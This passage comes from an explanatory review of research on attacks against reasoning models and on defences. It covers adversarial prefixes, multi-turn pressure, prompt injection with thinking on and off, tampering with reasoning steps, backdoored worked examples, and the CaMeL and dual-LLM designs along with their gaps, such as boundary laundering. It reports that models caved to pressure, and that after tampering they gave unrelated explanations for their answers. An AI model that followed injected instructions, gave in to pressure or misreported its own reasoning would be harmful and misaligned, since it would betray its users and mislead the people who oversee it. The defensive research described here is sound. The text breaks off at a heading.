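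The 30 irrelevant facts provide a check, because choosing them required no gradients. CODI kept 64% of its correct GSM8K answers and Llama 73%, while CoLaR kept 32% and the DeepSeek model 86%. The models that reasoned in words still did better in both pairs, but Llama's lead over CODI was only 9 points, compared with 55 under the white-box attack. The two leads are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average over fixed sentences and the second comes from a search for the worst prefix.

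Training is another possible explanation. CODI's developers had trained it further to compress written reasoning into vectors, while Llama received no matching extra training with written reasoning. CODI was also especially sensitive to numbers. On GSM8K, numbers appeared in 70% of the five-token prefixes that the search found for CODI and in about 1% of those it found for Llama. CODI's accuracy fell to 7.8% when Chen and colleagues allowed numbers in the prefixes, and to 26% when they barred them. This sensitivity could come from CODI's training rather than from its use of vectors.

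The text models had at most about two billion parameters, and the samples were 300 problems from GSM8K and 100 from each of the other sets. It is unclear whether the same gap would appear in a large commercial model.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly what the written steps do. They took Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in words, and swapped its reasoning between the original and attacked versions of each question.

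| Question | Reasoning taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original question | 70.7% |
| Original | Attacked question | 35.3% |
| Attacked | Attacked question | 32.3% |
| Attacked | Original question | 70.3% |

Restoring the model's original reasoning removed almost all of the attack's effect, even with the hostile prefix still in place. The attack therefore worked almost entirely by corrupting the written steps. This is encouraging for a defender who can check and repair those steps, but it also means that an attacker who could write to them directly wouldn't need the prefix. In CODI, restoring the original vectors raised accuracy only from 2.7% to 25.7%, well short of the original 56.0%, so part of the attack bypassed CODI's reasoning.

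Qwen3 also lost more than half of its accuracy, a larger share than either of the other two models that reasoned in words, so written steps alone don't guarantee much protection.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on questions about pictures, where the attacker could change the pixels very slightly. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the model that reasoned in words fell from 42% to 8.7%, while three latent models with the same base fell from 70% or more to between 0.3% and 6.3%. Written reasoning did somewhat better under attack but still failed on most questions. However, replacing the latent models' vectors with zeros usually changed their accuracy very little, so their hidden steps contributed almost nothing, and the comparison is close to one between written reasoning and no reasoning.

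Two of the other latent models give some evidence on whether supervising the steps helps. SIM-CoT, short for "supervised implicit chain-of-thought", and PCCoT both use the same small version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. Five-token prefixes reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 42.7% to 0.9% for SIM-CoT and from 48.3% to 1.1% for PCCoT. With the irrelevant facts, SIM-CoT kept 40% of its correct answers and PCCoT kept 44%. Supervision gave SIM-CoT no visible protection, but the two models differ in other ways, and the steps were vectors rather than sentences that a person could judge.

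### Arguing with a model

An attacker who is also the user can keep talking after the model answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with eight messages in random order. In these messages, the researchers asked whether the model was sure, suggested a particular wrong answer, expressed disappointment, insulted it, or claimed that experts or most people disagreed.

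Their main score gives more weight to early rounds:

$$\text{PWC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i \gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, each round counts for more than all the later ones together, so a model that gives in early can't make up for it by recovering.

Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without extended reasoning, though by a modest 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest initial accuracy but changed its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it first answered correctly. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, did so on 30 of 621. Messages that proposed a specific wrong answer were among the most effective against every model, while claims to be an expert were generally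 the least effective.

Because GPT-4o was the only comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of newer training data, greater size or different fine-tuning. The reasoning models also differed widely. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 260 questions and GPT-5.1 on 33, so how often a model changes its answers evidently depends on much more than whether it reasons in writing. The messages were fixed in advance, so the attack was not adaptive.

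Li and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which answers needed protection. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the words of its final answer. This confidence averaged 93.5% and was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. They suspect that writing a long justification makes a model confident whether or not it is right. If so, a defender can't rely on this measure to detect an answer that an attacker has corrupted.

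### Prompt injection with thinking on and off

A cleaner test would run the same model on the same attacks with and without written reasoning. Anthropic publishes such results for its Claude models, which can work with or without *extended thinking*, the company's name for long reasoning before a reply. In these tests, the user's question is innocent and the attack comes through other material the model reads.

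Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to attack with extended thinking on one benchmark reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026). The benchmark used attacks collected from human testers, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. The result surprised Anthropic, whose earlier Claude models had been more resistant with thinking. Anthropic was still investigating the cause, but an outside company, Gray Swan, ran the benchmark, and Anthropic's lack of access to the test scenarios limited the investigation. Anthropic did not find the same pattern for Opus 4.6 in its other tests.

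Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers newer models. The table combines the two cards and gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, first with extended thinking and then without it. The attacks differed between the two cards, so figures can be compared only within a cell.

| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|
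| *February card* | | | |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| *July card* | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0% / 17.4% | 7.1% / 6.2% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.3% / 6.0% | 0.9% / 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.7% / 4.3% |

Attacks succeeded less often with thinking in nine of these 18 comparisons and more often in eight, with one tie. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The computer tests in the July card, for example, used only 14 scenarios, and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one scenario. Other differences are large but inconsistent. Thinking more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser.

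This seems to conflict with the finding by Zaremba and colleagues that more reasoning reduced the success rate of web-page attacks to zero in most settings. Their planted instruction was only to output a single word, whereas Anthropic's browser test in July used attacks by professional testers. They also compared several amounts of reasoning, while Anthropic only switched it on or off. Perhaps reasoning helps a model dismiss a crude instruction but gives it more chances to see a clever one as relevant to the task. Neither card tests that explanation or reports results for models that differ only in whether their steps were judged during training.

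The figures also come from a single developer testing its own models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports prompt injection tests in only one setting, using attacks the company already knew about.

Separate safeguards made a much larger difference than thinking did. Anthropic's strongest combination uses one component to flag suspicious material before the model acts on it and another to block dangerous actions. With both running, the browser attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in one against Opus 4.8, whether or not the model used extended thinking.

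## Attacks on the reasoning steps of a single model

An attacker who controls only the question can influence the reasoning only through that question. An attacker with access to the reasoning might read it, which can reveal things the final answer leaves out, or alter it, which can change the answer. Open models and some commercial services display the reasoning, so anyone can read it. To alter it, an attacker has to insert text where the model's own reasoning normally goes.

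### When an attacker can read the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models harder to attack, but their attackers could not see that reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, dropped this condition and tested 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the reasoning length by *budget forcing*. When a model used up its token budget, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. If it was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

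The experiments covered three tasks. In 500 prompt injection tests, the passage a model had to work on also contained an unrelated question, and the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the passage. In 570 prompt extraction tests, a user tried to make the model reveal a secret passcode from its instructions. In the last task, the model received 450 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it refused them.

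Wu and colleagues scored the final answers and the reasoning separately. The table gives the share of attacks that a model resisted, from the smallest budget to the largest.

| Task | Only the final answer scored | Only the reasoning scored |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% → below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: a fall of roughly 60% |
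| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Falls of 20% to 40% |

The left-hand column shows that the earlier result from OpenAI's models also holds for smaller open models, including the lack of benefit on harmful requests. The right-hand column shows the opposite trend, which also appears in the averages over all 12 models for each of the three tasks.

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a probability argument. Let $T_i$ be the $i$-th token of the reasoning and $M$ the set of tokens that would count as a failure, such as a secret. The event $\mathcal{E}_L$ is that at least one of the first $L$ tokens belongs to $M$. A longer chain contains everything in the shorter one, so

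$$\Pr[\mathcal{E}_L] \le \Pr[\mathcal{E}_{L+1}].$$

If every token also has at least a small chance $p$ of being in $M$, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr[\mathcal{E}_L] \ge 1 - (1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.01\%$, this lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The calculation is the same as for a system that fails if any one step fails, with tokens in place of steps.

The first inequality always holds, but the second depends on the risk never falling below $p$. A model that has recognised an injected question and moved on may be very unlikely to answer it later. The argument also does not cover the final answer, which the model writes after its reasoning and which can leave out whatever went wrong there. Both columns of the table can therefore be right.

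The importance of the right-hand column depends on the attacker's goal, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A passcode is leaked once it appears anywhere the attacker can see, and dangerous instructions are as usable in the reasoning as in the answer. But someone who plants a question in a document normally wants to change the answer. If the model answers the planted question in its reasoning but not in its final answer, the attack has failed, even though it counts as a success under this scoring. The largest fall in the table, from about 90% to below 20%, is therefore the least worrying in practice.

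Newer models also leak information through their reasoning. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) gave three open models fictional customer records to protect. Their attacks extracted data in 629 of 6,000 runs, and in 21% of those 629 the data appeared only in the reasoning. A filter that checked only final answers would have missed these leaks. Some models recognised the attack but still wrote out the records in their reasoning.

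### Why hiding the reasoning is not enough

A provider can hide the reasoning from users, but some models now call tools while they reason, for example to search the web or send a message. A sensible answer afterwards doesn't undo the call. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls into their reasoning, then giving them material with planted instructions to make a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, resisted 100% of these attacks with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 87% with 8,000. The models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so this is only preliminary evidence about models that have it.

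Attackers can also extract reasoning that a model is meant to hide. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, participants made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt may be low, but an attacker needs only one success to expose the secret.

### How an attacker could alter the reasoning

Researchers usually insert altered steps by hand, but an outsider could insert them through the model's tools. If the model searches the web or runs a program while it reasons, the result appears in the middle of its reasoning.

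An attacker may not need access to a model's reasoning if the model mistakes other text for it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent who wrote a piece of text. Developers mark the user's words and the model's reasoning with different tags, but when the tags and the writing style disagreed, the style had more influence. Illendula and colleagues tested two models and found that malicious requests placed in a document succeeded in up to 50% of runs when they resembled the model's own reasoning, but never when they resembled a user's instructions. The highest success rate for the less vulnerable model was 16%. The imitations came from reasoning the target model had produced for the same task, so they may have succeeded partly because of the plan they contained, not only their style.

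### An answer supplied before the reasoning

The simplest way to tamper with a model's reasoning is to put a conclusion at the start, so that the model has to reject that conclusion to reach a different answer. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes an earlier version, the preemptive answer attack, in which a harmless-looking false premise biases everything that follows.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for 50 kinds of list, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a decision to leave that item out, with a reason, into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The share of lists containing the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the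 reason given. DeepSeek-R1 resisted most often, keeping the item in 44% of lists when the planted reason was plausible but only 26% when the reason was a hatred of humans.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation. They acknowledged the planted reasoning in 1% to 18% of cases when it gave an absurd reason. When the reason was plausible, the rate ranged from 14% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 71% for the larger. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore an unreliable way to detect tampering with its reasoning.

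These lists have no correct answer, so the model could not tell from the question that the planted decision was wrong. But a model that starts with "the papers support yes" could read the ten papers and find that they don't. The experiment shows how readily models accept a decision that appears to be their own, but not how often they would accept one that the evidence contradicts.

### An error inserted into a step

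In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to introduce an error, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

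| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the tasks they found harder. Even when the researchers introduced the same kind of error, a changed number or operator, Gemma followed it 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Making the numerical error larger or smaller changed these rates by no more than 4 percentage points. Gemma also followed early errors more often than late ones. It followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through.

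Some of the rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked the labels on a random sample and found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% in the original labels. This was still higher than the rate on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%), so the order of the three benchmarks did not change.

The distilled DeepSeek model did much better. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work, but it may simply have copied the right answer from its main reasoning. They altered only the steps the model wrote after that reasoning had ended, and the original reasoning may still have been available to it. An attacker who altered the main reasoning might have had more success.

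### A changed result at the end

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took correct reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written and changed digits in its results, but left the steps unchanged. They gave the altered reasoning to several reasoning models together with the original problem, describing it as the model's previous thinking. In one case, a single digit of a 15-digit product was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication with correct intermediate sums, then gave the altered product as its answer.

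The score for one changed digit is 0.5 if the model gives the correct digit and 1 if it gives the attacker's. An average score of $R$ therefore means that the model gave the attacker's digit in a share $2R - 1$ of the problems. On word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao gave the attacker's digit every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never.

Warning the models about possible errors helped only some of them. The share fell to about two-thirds for DeepSeek-R1 and to zero for o1, stayed at 100% for Kimi and Doubao, and rose from zero to half for o3-mini. A stronger method, which also controlled how the reply began, reduced DeepSeek-R1's share to zero.

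The study used only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave no answer at all, so one or two problems could account for much of the difference between models. The researchers also pasted the altered reasoning into the prompt instead of inserting it into the model's own reasoning. Still, the basic effect has more recent support. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that models reading a chain of thought, especially small models, tend to follow its stated final answer.

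Late errors did little damage in Jia and Mu's experiment, while a change at the very end did much more here, perhaps because the attacker changed something different. After a false step near the end, most of the correct work is still in place and the model still has to finish the problem, whereas it can simply copy a false result. In several cases, the models spent less time on the problem after seeing the altered reasoning, sometimes by 60% or more, apparently because they accepted the result after only a brief check.

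### Corrupted worked examples

Developers often put a few solved problems in a prompt to show the model how to reason. An attacker who can change these examples can influence the model's reasoning. In BadChain, a 2024 attack, corrupted examples made a model give a wrong answer the attacker had chosen whenever a question contained a trigger. *BadThink* (2025) notes that BadChain worked without any access to the model. The attacker only needs a way to change the prompt, perhaps through a shared collection of examples that developers copy from. Tests on ordinary questions may not reveal the problem, because those questions are unlikely to contain the trigger.

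The false examples in Zaremba and colleagues' many-shot attack stopped working when the model reasoned for longer, but the prompt included an instruction to ignore those examples. Developers normally provide worked examples for the model to imitate, so longer reasoning might not protect it from false ones in that setting.

### Noticing an error and recovering from it

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after an inserted error has corrupted their earlier reasoning. How often they notice the error is harder to measure. In Jia and Mu's main results, Gemma openly corrected 27% of the errors, ignored 45% but still recovered, and followed 28%. An automatic judge classified each recovery as correcting or ignoring the error, and the results depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Across four versions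 of the instructions, the share of recoveries classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Human raters thought the original judge had counted too many corrections, so the true correction rate is probably below 27%.

Recognising bad reasoning is also different from recovering from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, science and programming. When shown a piece of reasoning and asked about it, most models could tell that it was empty rambling or answered a different question. They were much worse at recognising reasoning that addressed the right question but contained mistakes.

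When the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, all the models did worse on the problems, even with passages they could easily recognise as irrelevant. They tended to continue on the topic of the inserted text. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to do this when the irrelevant passage was short. When the inserted reasoning was incorrect, adding a remark about thinking again helped considerably, but the models still did worse than when they solved the problem from scratch.

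In another test, Yang and colleagues inserted harmful requests into a model's reasoning while it was solving a harmless problem. The smallest models produced the fewest harmful answers. Among the distilled DeepSeek models, however, smaller models produced more harmful answers when the attack came through the user's message, so a model's resistance to attacks in the user's message may not predict its resistance to altered reasoning.

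A defender might do better by examining the model's internal activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations to predict whether a model's reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence barely differed between wrong and correct reasoning, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5. The internal signal could be used to flag errors, but Yuan and colleagues could not use it to repair them. The models also made these errors without any attacker's involvement, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might be able to evade it.

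### Faithful reasoning and edited steps

Researchers also edit a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the answer, as it must if a person is to monitor the model by reading that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did later. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises these early results as showing that models often gave the same answer when their reasoning was shortened or corrupted.

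By the standard of faithfulness, changing a step should change the answer, because that shows the stated reasoning drives the answer. But it also means that an attacker who can edit the step can control the answer. Gemma's 3.9% on GSM8K is reassuring for security but worrying for faithfulness, and its 64.5% on multistep arithmetic is the reverse. Jia and Mu see a problem here for monitoring. Reading the written reasoning reveals little on easy tasks, because it often doesn't affect the answer. It does affect the answer on hard tasks, but a monitor has to catch a false step before the model acts on it.

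Process supervision could sharpen the conflict. If training on the steps makes a model rely on them more, as fine-tuning on good reasoning did in Yu and colleagues' experiments, edited steps may also do more damage. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared models that differed only in process supervision.

However, a model can be vulnerable to edited reasoning without relying on its own. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared removing a model's reasoning with replacing it with incorrect reasoning. Removing it changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need it. Incorrect reasoning changed answers more often. In a task about spotting anachronisms, the models' own reasoning added less to accuracy than in any other task, but incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

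It should also be possible to build a system with the opposite combination, whose answers depend on its reasoning but not on an attacker's edits. Let $d$ be the probability that an edited step changes the answer if the system accepts it, and $m$ the probability that the system fails to reject the edit. If it replaces every rejected step with a correct one, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = d \times m.$$

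Faithful reasoning requires a high $d$, so the system is secure only if $m$ is low. If $d$ is 64.5%, as it is for Gemma on arithmetic, and the system misses 10% of edits, the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time.

A system can reliably reject edits to its reasoning only if it can identify the source of each step. The model can't do this reliably by itself, because it can mistake text that imitates its style for its own. Ordinary software can keep a protected record of the text the model generated and accept only that text as its reasoning. A tester could then make the same edit twice, once with permission to change the record and once without. The answer should change only in the first case.

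The system also needs to check the claims in a step using something other than the reasoning that contains them. A calculator can check a sum. Another model call could check a claim about a medical trial against the paper, without seeing the suspect reasoning. When a check fails, the system should delete the bad step and restart from the last one that passed. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that leaving the step in place and asking the model to reconsider would be less effective.

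In the iron-supplement example, these checks would catch an attacker who edited the reasoning to say that the fourth trial found a benefit when the paper reported none. They would miss the original attack, in which the paper itself is false, because the model itself would write the false finding. The record would show that the step was genuine, and the finding would match the paper.

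## Keeping untrusted text away from the steps that decide

A model call that never receives the fourth paper can't follow an instruction hidden in it, however cleverly it is worded. This is probably the best argument for decomposition, because the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack, and a single model that reads everything together can't have it.

### Sub-questions in fresh contexts

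Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They were studying the faithfulness of written reasoning, but one of their measures works as a simple attack. They changed each question so that the user also suggested a particular wrong answer and asked what the model thought.

They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers sub-questions in one continuous text, with the user's suggestion still in the prompt. In *factored decomposition*, one call reads the question and lists sub-questions, and a separate call answers each of them without seeing anything else. The model then revises the list, filling in answers that later sub-questions depend on, and repeats this until it has enough information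 to answer the original question. A last call reads that question with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses the final answer. For example, if the question is whether one band formed before another, one call answers when the first band formed and another answers when the second did. Neither call receives the user's suggestion unless a sub-question includes it.

The model was an early version of Claude, and the 1,200 multiple-choice questions came from four collections.

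| Method | Accuracy on the plain question | Change when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | −16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought on plain questions but more accurate under attack, at about 73% compared with 65%. The benefit came from answering the sub-questions in separate contexts, since the model lost even more accuracy when it answered them in one context.

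The protection was partial, perhaps because the suggestion still appeared in both the call that lists the sub-questions and the call that gives the final answer. A second kind of bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", changed accuracy by less than 3 points for all three reasoning methods, too little to show a difference between them.

Factored decomposition also made the final answer depend more on the steps. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step, the answer changed 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought. This dependence makes the reasoning more faithful, but it also makes the answer more vulnerable to edited steps.

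Suggestions still influence newer models' answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that cues such as a professor's opinion typically made reasoning models switch to the suggested answer 10% to 30% of the time, while chance alone changed 1% to 5% of answers. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the related model without reasoning training. A person who reads a reasoning model's output therefore has a better chance of noticing the influence.

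### Two models and a controller

Prompt injection can do more damage when a system can act. Suppose the user with the iron-supplement question also asks the system to email the answer to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the fourth paper might tell it to send the user's private files to the attacker as well.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed a defence that uses two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the *controller*, passes information between them. When the quarantined model summarises a paper, the controller stores the summary under a name such as "summary 1" and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can ask the controller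 to display or send the summary, but it never reads the text. The one exception is an answer from a fixed list of categories, which the controller can check before passing it on.

An ordinary pipeline doesn't have this protection. Willison warned that if a call reads hostile text and writes free text for the next call, its output may include the hostile instruction. In the iron-supplement pipeline, for example, the report on the fourth paper could repeat a hidden instruction word for word.

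Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another flaw that he hadn't noticed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to "address 1" as planned.

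### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

CaMeL keeps the two models but adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model acts as a *planner*. It reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before the system opens any untrusted text. The program determines which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions.

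When the program needs something from an untrusted document, it calls the quarantined model, or *reader*, with a question and usually a required format, such as an email address. The reader can only return a value.

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to each value, which record its sources and who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources:

$$\text{sources}(f(a, b)) = \text{sources}(a) \cup \text{sources}(b).$$

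Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy might allow emails to trusted addresses but require the user's approval for any others. The plan for the iron-supplement request could look like this:

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | Recorded source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the colleague's address | Contacts tool | The user's contacts |
| Fetch the ten papers | Search tool | Ten outside documents |
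| Extract each trial's design and finding | Reader, in a fixed format | The paper it read |
| Combine the findings into an answer | Reader or ordinary code | All ten papers |
| Email the answer to the colleague | Email tool, after a policy check | |

An instruction in the fourth paper to send private files elsewhere has no effect, because the plan contains no step that sends files. In Bob's case, the address would carry a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the interpreter would stop the email or ask the user about it.

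The guarantee for the plan is easy to state. Let $q$ be the user's request, $u$ the untrusted text and $\pi$ the plan. The planner never receives $u$, so for every possible $u$,

$$P(\pi \mid q, u) = P(\pi \mid q).$$

This holds even for an adaptive attacker with white-box access to both models. It therefore puts an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success, which failed attacks can't do, but only for one kind of attack. If the software works as designed, injected text has no chance of adding a step to the plan. The equation does not cover the answer, which still depends on $u$.

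CaMeL also makes more work for people. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who have to approve many actions may start approving everything without looking.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or an online bank account, and 629 test cases with injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

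Later tests by other groups also found that the attacks failed, but they found a larger loss in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks with no attack present. The team's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. It lets the model see each tool result before choosing its next action. The team had an interest in its own system doing well, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen and needs detailed descriptions of their format.

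In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added those descriptions and compared CaMeL with undefended agents. They split each AgentDojo task among several agents, with one in charge of the others, and ran 949 attacked cases for every model and defence. The last column gives results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
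|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL probably doesn't show that it is secure either, because it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and may have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

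On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an undefended agent opens a file and finds that it needs another, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan provided for that case. Stronger planners should anticipate more of these cases, so the drop in completed tasks may continue to shrink.

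### Gaps between protected parts

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that protecting every agent does not protect the whole system. They built an assistant in which one CaMeL agent directed two others, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the assistant to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

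The first two agents followed their original plans. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which it wrote as one piece of text. The messaging agent treated all of that text as its user's request, so its planner trusted the hidden instruction and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Every attack that succeeded in their tests with CaMeL in each agent worked this way. They also prove that any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source is vulnerable to it if users can make a fairly ordinary range of requests.

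Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by giving each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. This reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The gap supports the argument that each interface gives an attacker another way in, but the fix shows that a designer can close this one with ordinary software.

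The tags can fail too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) constructed small programs that get secrets past CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays the same and CaMeL never marks it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. They also found that CaMeL's tag tracking does not cover the step that restarts failed programs. An attacker who can cause repeated restarts could therefore learn a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts the policy blocks.

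Garby and colleagues responded with a programming language in which every value carries a label, and used proof-checking software to verify that secrets can't affect what an outsider sees, except for whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that developers label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) instead adds checks on the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when the plan is about to use a tool.

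An attacker may be able to exploit a plan without changing it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer, describes *branch steering*, in which false data makes a legitimate plan take the branch the attacker wants. If the iron-supplement plan emailed a recommendation to a clinic only when the papers supported a benefit, a forged paper could trigger that email without containing any instructions. The extended design kept at most 57% of the performance of the larger commercial models.

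### A false finding needs no instruction

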